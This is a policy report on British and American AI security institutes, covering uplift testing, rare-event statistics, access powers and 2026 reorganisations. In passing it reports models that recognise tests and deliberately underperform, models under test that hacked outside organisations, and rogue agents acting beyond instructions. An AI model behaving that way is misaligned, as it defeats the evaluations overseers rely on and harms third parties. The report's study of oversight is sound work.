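# Government AI safety institutes and the national-security handling of AI misuse

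## What would a separate track for catastrophic AI misuse be?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain described its plan for one in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, November 2023), and the United States founded a counterpart soon afterwards. Much of their work now concerns what a malicious person could do with a model, such as hacking a computer network or making a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the harm people do with AI is more ordinary, such as fraud, fake intimate images, privacy breaches and deceptive products. These fall to consumer-protection, data-protection and online-safety regulators, which have their own laws and rarely deal with weapons. The question is whether the institutes are becoming a separate government track for the worst cases, as counter-terrorism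 is separate from ordinary policing.

A separate track here means that a class of harm has its own mandate, staff, information, means of action and oversight, apart from those for ordinary offences. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or very large damage, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. This excludes accidents and damage that AI systems do without anyone asking for it. Everyday harm is frequent harm that is limited in each case, though the total can be enormous.

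The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. It describes its main tasks as testing leading AI systems before and after release and informing governments about the risks. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or the US center), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's page on the center, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.

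### What the institutes measure

Both bodies study frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify keeps changing, and lawmakers have tried to define the category by danger instead of rank. A draft NIST guide to misuse risk quotes the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 US executive order, which covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples include models that substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that automatically find and exploit software flaws across many targets.

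Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that hold its parameters, because anyone can then copy them and the developer can't recall them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still add a filter or close an account after release, but misuse may have happened by then.

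Evaluators would most like to know the uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available means. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and textbooks, and 25 of 100 comparable novices complete it with a search engine, textbooks and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model may contain a lot of information about a pathogen and still give almost no uplift if a library would have served as well. Methods for measuring uplift are unsettled. The US center asked for public comment on draft guidance only on 24 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 22 February. It announced the draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

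Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. They complicate the measurement because a model that could help a poisoner may refuse to. In comments on an earlier NIST draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) objected that developers could not know which safeguards reduce risk, and proposed that an uplift study give each group of participants a version of the same model with a different level of protection. The difference in results between groups would then measure each safeguard's effect.

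### Why states keep the two kinds of threat apart

British policing offers a close precedent because it handles terrorism separately from fraud and cyber crime. The City of London Police is the national lead force for fraud, and in January 2026 it fully opened Report Fraud, a single service where victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland report fraud and cyber crime. The force says these offences make up around half of all crime in the UK. Terrorism cases go to Counter Terrorism Policing, whose *Our Network* describes eleven regional counter-terrorism and intelligence units around a national headquarters. Its officers investigate suspects alongside MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Counter Terrorism Policing has a much smaller caseload, reporting more than 800 live investigations and about 250 arrests a year.

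The US Federal Trade Commission, which describes itself in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) as the nation's primary consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in July 2006 for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats because, according to an archived version of the FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, "even a single incident could be catastrophic". Its overriding aim was prevention.

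The clearest reason for such a body is how severe a single event could be. Total losses are the wrong measure, because in most years fraud costs Britain and America far more money than terrorism does. Society can absorb many small losses through banks, courts and insurers, but a single release of a dangerous pathogen could overwhelm the hospitals needed to treat its victims.

Catastrophic misuse also causes harm that can't be reversed. In fiscal 2025 the FTC brought 40 enforcement actions over fraudulent schemes and obtained more than $1.8 billion in redress for consumers. This approach finds the culprit after the harm is done and returns some of the money. It is imperfect even for less severe crimes. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams alone in 2025, and a victim of a fake intimate image may never get it off the internet. Redress can't undo mass death, so the state has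 to act before there is a victim or a completed crime. That requires surveillance and undercover work, which few people would accept as a routine response to toll-road scams.

The two kinds of work also treat information in opposite ways. A consumer agency tries to share what it knows with everyone, and the FTC publishes the wording that scammers use. A counter-terrorism officer who published the details of a plot would warn the plotters and might expose an informant. Disclosure is even more dangerous with biological weapons, because an exact description of the threat can serve as instructions. Governments therefore classify information. Officials mark it according to the damage that its disclosure would do, and the law restricts who may see it. A security clearance, granted after background checks, allows a person to see material up to a given level, though in practice they also need a reason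 to see the particular item. At the local level, older UK government guidance on policing describes a Special Branch in each force that gathered intelligence on people of national-security interest, and regional counter-terrorism hubs that worked closely with it and with MI5.

### Learning without incidents

The remaining reason is statistical, and it bears directly on AI. If a country records 100,000 frauds a year, each independent of the others, chance alone would typically move the annual count by about 316 (the square root of 100,000), or 0.3%. A measure that cut fraud by 5% would remove 5,000 cases, about sixteen times the chance variation, and the effect would probably be visible in even one month's figures. Real counts are harder to interpret, because one gang can send millions of texts and a new reporting service may draw in victims who would once have kept quiet. But there is plenty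 of data for working out why a count changed. For example, the FTC (2026) traced part of the 40% rise in reports of government-imposter scams in 2025 to fake messages about overdue tolls.

If mass-casualty attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10λ). That chance falls below 5% when λ exceeds about 0.3, so ten years without an attack would rule out rates above about 0.3 a year at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. With no events in T years, the 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/T.

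A rate of 0.3 attacks a year means about one attack every three years. At that rate, a country has only a 5% chance of going ten years without an attack, compared with 99% for a country that averages one attack in a thousand years. A quiet decade therefore makes the higher rate less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a country in serious danger may have been lucky. It also barely helps distinguish a rate of one attack in a thousand years from one in a hundred, which would still leave a 90% chance of a quiet decade.

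The rule more often appears in a form that counts trials. If each year is a trial, with or without an attack, the exact upper limit after ten years without one is a 26% chance per year, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. The two versions agree, since at an average of 0.3 attacks a year, about 26% of years would contain at least one. The 3/n shortcut would give 30%, but it is accurate only above roughly 30 trials.

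Judging whether a countermeasure works is harder still. Suppose a new safeguard halves the rate from 0.3 to 0.15 attacks a year. The chance of a decade without an attack rises from 5% to 22%, so an official could not confidently conclude from ten quiet years that the safeguard had worked, or from one attack that it had failed. Showing from the record alone that the rate was below one attack per century would take 300 years without an attack.

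All this assumes that attacks occur at a constant rate and independently of one another, and that the record of them is complete. AI weakens the constant-rate assumption most. If a new model makes an attack easier, the rate of attacks before its release is weak evidence about the rate afterwards, and developers now release stronger models several times a year.

Security bodies make up for the shortage of real cases partly by counting near misses. MI5 and Counter Terrorism Policing have together disrupted 19 late-stage plots since the start of 2020, roughly three a year, which gives them far more to learn from than completed attacks alone would. However, the count rises with the skill of the investigators as well as with the number of plotters. The FBI has also relied on early warning. It placed weapons coordinators in all 56 field offices to cultivate contacts in industry, universities and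 public health who will call if something looks wrong, a practice it called setting tripwires. ScienceBlog's *Identifying the Vulnerabilities* (2016) also describes FBI staff who build elaborate disaster scenarios and test how well emergency responders cope. A pre-deployment evaluation is similar, in that the evaluator sets up the dangerous task artificially because waiting for real cases would be slow and unacceptable.

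### What separation costs

All of these precedents are connected to ordinary work. Counter Terrorism Policing brings together the 43 police forces of England and Wales and those of Scotland and Northern Ireland. It also depends on the public, who contacted its hotline and online service around 22,000 times in a year. After review, about one in five of those reports went to officers. Teachers, doctors and others refer roughly 7,000 people a year over fears of radicalisation, and about 65% of them turn out to need other services, such as mental-health care. A specialist body without links to ordinary ones would lose most of its early warnings.

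A separate name does not guarantee separate resources. *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the FBI leadership's focus on violent crime and immigration had left counterintelligence understaffed while foreign espionage was growing. The FBI's March budget request to Congress (FBI, 2026) includes a Weapons of Mass Destruction Program in the budget unit for counterterrorism and counterintelligence, but it does not list the weapons directorate among the divisions of the National Security Branch, where the directorate used to sit. It is easy to move staff away from rare threats because nothing visible happens when they leave, though by the rule of three, a lack of incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low.

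The everyday side is also divided. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from Congress's auditors, found that at least 13 federal agencies work to counter scams, each largely on its own. A gap between the institutes and the regulators could therefore reflect ordinary fragmentation in government, so the gap alone doesn't show that a separate track exists.

### Five tests of a separate track

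No law or official paper specifies what such a track must have, so this report uses five tests of its own, generalised from the police and FBI precedents. A separate track has (1) a mandate defined by severity, (2) security-cleared staff with threat information, (3) access to the models, (4) someone able to act on the findings and (5) its own oversight.

A mandate defined by severity is hard to write because nobody knows the death toll in advance, so lawmakers list kinds of weapon instead. The US legal definition of a weapon of mass destruction covers any weapon that spreads toxic chemicals, a biological agent or dangerous radiation, but it also covers any bomb, rocket or grenade, even though a grenade seldom kills many people. Listing weapons works tolerably well for nerve agents but badly for cyber attacks, where the same software flaw can let a thief steal card numbers or a hostile state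 shut down a hospital. An institute has such a mandate if its remit covers the gravest uses of AI and leaves the common ones to others, even if the boundary is rough.

The staffing test requires both that evaluators hold clearances and that someone share the relevant secrets with them, because a clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. An evaluator who knows which groups are trying to make which agent, and where they get stuck, can test whether a model would get them past that point. Without that knowledge, the evaluator has to guess which tasks matter.

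Government access to AI models has no good parallel in policing. Many firms sell chemicals and laboratory equipment, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a government could in principle examine every frontier model before release. It needs access early enough for its findings to change the developer's plans. It should also be able to test versions without safeguards, because testing only the protected version can't show whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it. If access rests on a voluntary agreement, the developer can end it at any time.

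The power to act on a finding can belong to a body other than the institute. MI5 officers, for example, cannot arrest people, but the police can, and the arrangement works because the two investigate together. For AI, action could mean delaying a release, requiring a stronger filter, cutting off a customer's access or arresting a customer. Reporting a finding only to the developer is not enough, because the developer can ignore it.

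Oversight is the easiest of the five to forget. Courts, journalists and parliamentary committees check a regulator largely by reading what it publishes, which they cannot do with classified work. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who may see secret material, oversees MI5. An AI track would need a similar group from outside the institute, with their own security clearances, who can ask whether the tests were sound and whether anyone acted on the results.

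A body can pass some of these tests and fail others, and which ones it passes is more informative than how many. An institute with a mandate, cleared staff and access to the models, but nobody with the power to act, is a well-informed laboratory. If it gains that power without oversight, it is closer to a secret regulator.

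## How did the UK institute turn to security, and what powers does it have?

The UK institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023, with £100 million to spend. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The advisory board that the government named in September 2023 included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

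In November 2023, at the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute, began its plan for it by noting that AI had advanced rapidly and unpredictably. The institute accordingly had a broad remit, and at the launch the government promised to examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

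### What the new name changed

Labour came to power in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make child abuse images. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

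Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He argued that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He had also told the institute to take a leading part in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Work on bias would stay with his ministry, which ran a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI and a programme on AI assurance (checking that a system does what its supplier promises).

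Yet Kyle also said in the February announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. Taken literally, Kyle's two positions conflict, because the institute gained a team and lost a subject. The later record mostly supports the claim of continuity, at least for the laboratory. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about the institute's future role, the minister Baroness Lloyd listed its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. Of these, only criminal misuse was new since 2023. GCHQ's director also sat on the first advisory board, which supports Hogarth's claim.

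The 2025 announcement changed the institute's remit mainly at the edges. The government put in writing that bias, a common kind of AI harm, belonged elsewhere, which was a step towards the severity-based mandate that a separate track needs. But it also added fraud, a very common crime, and whether fraud belongs there is an open question, as it is for other cases that fall between the two kinds of body. The new boundary therefore separated crime and security from fairness, but not rare catastrophes from frequent harm.

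### A move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first week. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved from that department to the Cabinet Office, though its website still lists the old one. The Cabinet Office coordinates the rest of government and has long housed the secretariat of the National Security Council. It also took over AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Science and innovation went to the business ministry, and online safety to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Cabinet Office named no department to take over Kyle's work on bias.

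This reorganisation probably did more than the renaming to separate the institute from the regulators. The old science ministry shared responsibility for Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, with the culture ministry (DCMS). DCMS now has sole charge of Ofcom (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*), so no ministry is now responsible for both the institute and online safety.

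There is little sign that Burnham intended this. His government's stated reason was that technology belongs in every ministry because it underlies every industry and public service. Ball thinks AI policy may end up spread so thinly that nobody is in control of it, and found it unclear how much of it the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day. The separation may therefore result as much from ordinary government disorganisation as from any plan for catastrophic misuse.

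The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister. Burnham set up an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one, that is chaired by Lord Vallance and reports directly to him as prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows how closely the institute and the taskforce overlap. Until the end of September, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Such personal links get findings to the top of government quickly, but they depend on who holds the posts.

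The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays less than the companies do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists recruiting such people among the institute's main successes. Its budget is less clear. The government said in November 2026 that it had added £500 million to £200 million from the previous spending review, but the money covers frontier-model testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share could be a small part of the total.

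Three government partners supply knowledge that a team of AI specialists would lack. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, helps assess what models can do in dual-use science, which can serve medicine or industry but also weapons. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, is the national technical authority on cyber security. The Home Office shares the criminal misuse team with the institute. The institute also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that studies threats to and from AI systems. These arrangements resemble the way counter-terrorism police work beside MI5, although the public description of them covers joint research and assessment but no joint operations against suspects.

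### Research without a culprit

A large part of the institute's research agenda deals with dangers from AI models themselves, rather than from criminals who use them. Its researchers work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, and on control, which means preventing serious damage even if alignment fails. Kyle ended his letter to Onwurah explaining the turn to security by warning that risks might come from models as well as from malicious people, and that the government could not ignore them.

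The institute's work on persuasion is also hard to classify purely as security research. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published the study in *Science*. A hostile state might use a persuasive chatbot to interfere in an election, but a charity could use the same chatbot to raise money, and a fraudster could use it to steal a pensioner's savings. Officials can't tell from a measure of the chatbot's persuasiveness which of these uses to expect.

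Keeping such work beside the weapons tests is practical because both need early access to the same models and many of the same skills. They also depend on each other. A tester who asks a model to plan an attack learns little if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, so research on whether models behave honestly when tested helps make misuse tests reliable.

However, the institute looks less like a counter-terrorism unit than its new name suggests, since it shares much of its work publicly. Its software for running evaluations, Inspect, is open source, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to go further by setting requirements for private firms that test AI, and by studying ways to identify and trace AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little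 supervision). They warn against overstretching its staff, and acknowledge that setting requirements for testing firms would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, which now covers only security research.

### Access by consent

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It can test models before release only if developers agree, and some have declined. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reports that the Commons science committee found that the institute could not get some developers' models for this testing, although companies had agreed to it at the Bletchley summit. The committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

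Access had improved by 2026, when Narayan told Reuters, in remarks quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, that Britain's early access to frontier models was "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States. A few weeks later, in September, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe this as a request, but Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, writes that the Trump administration blocked all testing bodies outside the United States. British testers regained access after 17 days.

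Seventeen days is long enough for a developer to release a model before British testers have seen it. The episode also showed that the institute needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. According to Narayan, Britain kept its access through diplomacy, including a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations General Assembly.

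Dependence on developers' goodwill may also have less visible effects. The government used the same announcement to rename the institute and to introduce a partnership with Anthropic, which would help it look for uses of AI in public services and research. The institute has since expanded its own research collaboration with Google DeepMind. A government that wants investment and software from a company has some reason to be tactful about that company's models. This does not prove that the institute has softened a finding, but a body with a legal right of access would have less to lose by offending a developer.

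The institute also cannot stop a company from releasing a system. It can report a problem to the developer, tell ministers, or publish its findings, but others have to act on them. In October 2026 Narayan told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That this was given as advice suggests that the minister had no power to forbid a release.

### The package of 12 October 2026

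Narayan gave that advice in a speech at Imperial College London, on the day he announced a set of measures to Parliament. The written version, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), begins with three dangers: deepfakes that defraud people, "nudification" tools that humiliate and blackmail them, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. Nearly all the rest concerns cyber attacks and AI agents that act beyond their instructions. Narayan offered nothing new there for victims of deepfakes, whose problems he and the culture secretary were addressing separately.

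The most concrete measure was defensive. In two pilot programmes, experts from the Government Cyber Unit used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, where programs' source code is stored, across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. According to Muncaster, he also said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The shorter repair time may matter more than the number of vulnerabilities found, because finding a flaw does not protect anyone until it is fixed.

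The institute's own part was smaller but moved it closer to operations. With the NCSC and DCMS, it began to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The concern was practical because models under test had already hacked outside organisations in several cases. The plans were at an early stage, and Narayan spoke only of first steps. But incident response, unlike model evaluation, would give the institute's staff a part in deciding what the state does.

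Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said the government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help verify developers' claims. The speech itself, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), gave the institute a significant role in shaping international technical standards.

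He was more cautious about legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The government would consider adding ways to report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and review serious AI incidents so that others could learn from them. These were ideas to discuss with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. None would have given the institute a right to see a model.

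### The directors' letter and Burnham's reply

Seven weeks later, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about a different danger in a letter dated 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, had asked the question that prompted the reading, and he published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

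The directors noted that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said this might eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, though they called the extent of this highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors concluded, with high uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

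*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the directors' evidence. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The directors also drew on the institute's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures show that AI is taking over much of the work, but they do not measure how much faster the work gets done, which is where the directors' uncertainty matters most. If AI takes over most tasks but the slowest ones still need people or scarce computers, progress speeds up much less than AI's share of the work suggests.

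The letter's subject is as relevant as its conclusion to the question of a separate track. The security institute used its direct access to the prime minister to warn him about losing control of AI, and the passages that Burnham read out do not mention terrorists, hostile states or criminals. Burnham was clearly concerned about misuse too. He told the same committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack that had probably used AI had also just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline.

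Burnham answered the letter mainly with diplomacy. He set out four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact and hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- People keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
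- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies, a much closer arrangement than testing before release. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

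At home, the government replied with cyber security measures. It promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres and managed IT providers under its rules, requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and toughens fines. It also said it would table an amendment committing itself to review whether government services should come under the same rules, and publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. These measures could limit the damage that an attacker or a runaway agent does to a hospital, but they do little about the directors' main worry, the risk that arises inside the companies while they are building the model. On that risk, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

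### Should access rest on law?

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By July 2025 its position had softened. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lloyd said much the same to the Lords that October, in an answer on the institute's future role (also in Parallel Parliament). Under this approach, a bank's regulator, for example, deals with the bank's AI. That suits a biased lending model, but when a model helps someone make a nerve agent, there is no obvious point of use that a regulator already oversees.

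Ministers have since reopened the matter. In the summer of 2026, after the first incidents with rogue agents, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed likely to help, but that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism". In October he promised to legislate wherever necessary.

The refusals of 2024 are the strongest argument for a legal power. The companies that a government most needs to examine may be the least willing to let it in, and a voluntary scheme cannot compel them. The 2026 interruption also supports a legal power, but it is weaker evidence because the obstacle was the American government. A British law would have given the developers a reason to resist the White House, but a company whose staff, computers and largest customers are in the United States would probably have obeyed the American government anyway.

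Independence is another reason for a statute. Byrne told Burnham at the Liaison Committee that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. When an evaluator depends on a company's permission, the company may limit what the evaluator can publish as well as what it can test. A statute could set in advance what an institute may publish and what a company may keep secret.

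In his speech, Narayan used the history of factory inspection to argue that laws need skilled people to enforce them. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills before 1833, he said, but they achieved little until it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for combining law with expertise, but the institute has only the expertise, with over a hundred experts and no law to enforce.

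A serious objection to compulsion is that a developer could send only what a legal order requires and have its lawyers answer any questions. Developers that cooperate willingly can share unfinished models, switch off safeguards for the testers, and have their engineers explain odd results quickly. Parliament would also have to define which models the duty covers, and the definition might be out of date before the law took effect. In October, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks raised a similar difficulty about compulsory incident reporting, saying that its success would depend on which organisations it covers and on what counts as "frontier" and as an incident. She also warned against heavy regulation that harms British competitiveness, though her company sells security products and has an interest in the rules.

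Law-making is slow even when everyone agrees. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a Lords debate in which one peer welcomed a proposal for an AI bill covering all sectors, then asked for a committee of both Houses to take evidence on it first. Such scrutiny produces better statutes, but developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

These objections are strongest against routine compulsion and much weaker against a reserve power that the institute would use only when a developer refused to cooperate. Willing developers would notice little difference, and reluctant ones would negotiate knowing that the institute could compel them. The main drawback is that a company might share less in friendly talks if it feared that the institute could later use the information against it. Parliament could reduce that fear by giving enforcement to another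 body, much as the police make arrests for MI5, although companies might not trust the separation.

Even with access, the institute would still be unable to act on what it found. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Others concern independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, four large developers and the institute at a single session in October. The committee's MPs have pressed hardest for new powers, but their formal job is to examine the business and science ministry, and the institute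 has belonged to the Cabinet Office since July.

The law may already be changing. In late October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would go much further than anything in the 12 October package and could give the institute the compulsory access it lacks. But the government did not list any such power among the bill's main features on 30 November, and the committee still counted model access as a gap after Smith's report appeared. The bill had not become law by early December, so developers could still legally refuse the institute access.

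## How did the US center change, and who controls it now?

The US center cannot compel a developer to hand over a model either, and it has far less money than the UK institute and no permanent director. It is formally part of NIST, within the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick, but the White House took a growing part in running it during 2026.

### Three names in three years

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's administration set up within NIST after his October 2023 executive order on AI. At the launch, the Commerce Department asked it to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its work under Biden as defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. That remit was broad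 enough to cover both fake videos and biological weapons, but security was a large part of the work from early on. In late 2024 the institute began to lead the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that tests AI for risks to national security.

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said the center would keep commercial AI secure by national-security standards.

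Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other. Kyle replaced it with "security" to signal a focus on serious threats, whereas Lutnick wanted to reassure industry. The US center kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, and asked the public for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Many observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

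The third name has little to do with the center's work. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his Truth Social followers on two alternatives. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carries a revision date of 30 September. By 12 October Reuters was calling the center by its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so it probably took that name within about two weeks of the order.

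Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The order uses the new term much more broadly, for everything that federal law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as an email spam filter. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), concluded that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the range of technology that federal law covers. Trump also asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new legal definition for Congress within 60 days, a period that ended in late November.

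Agencies have adopted the term "superintelligence" (SI) unevenly. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both "SI" and "AI" on the same State Department page, and quoted California congressman Ted Lieu guaranteeing that, from next year, Congress will not use "SI" for ordinary AI.

### A mandate for weapons tests and for competition

The center's duties have hardly changed since June 2025. The list on its current page matches the one Lutnick published almost word for word. The two notable differences are that NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" and now refers to NIST staff in general instead of its Information Technology Laboratory, which does its computing research. The duties changed substantially between 2023 and 2025, when the authentication of AI-generated content disappeared from the list and international competition became prominent.

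NIST says the center should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its present mandate does not cover fraud, bias or fake intimate images. In this respect the American body is closer to a separate track than the British one, whose remit includes fraud and child abuse images.

NIST does not define "demonstrable", but the word seems to favour dangers that an evaluator can show in a test over those supported by argument. Testing for cyber attacks is fairly simple, because the evaluator can build a copy of a company network and see whether the model breaks in. Evaluators cannot make a biological weapon as a test, so they have to show that the model helps with the steps leading up to one. When Lutnick announced the list, the danger of a model escaping its developer's control was still supported mostly by argument. By the autumn of 2026, there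 had been enough reports of AI agents running out of control to make that danger demonstrable too. The center could study it under the words "such as", but nobody has added it to the list.

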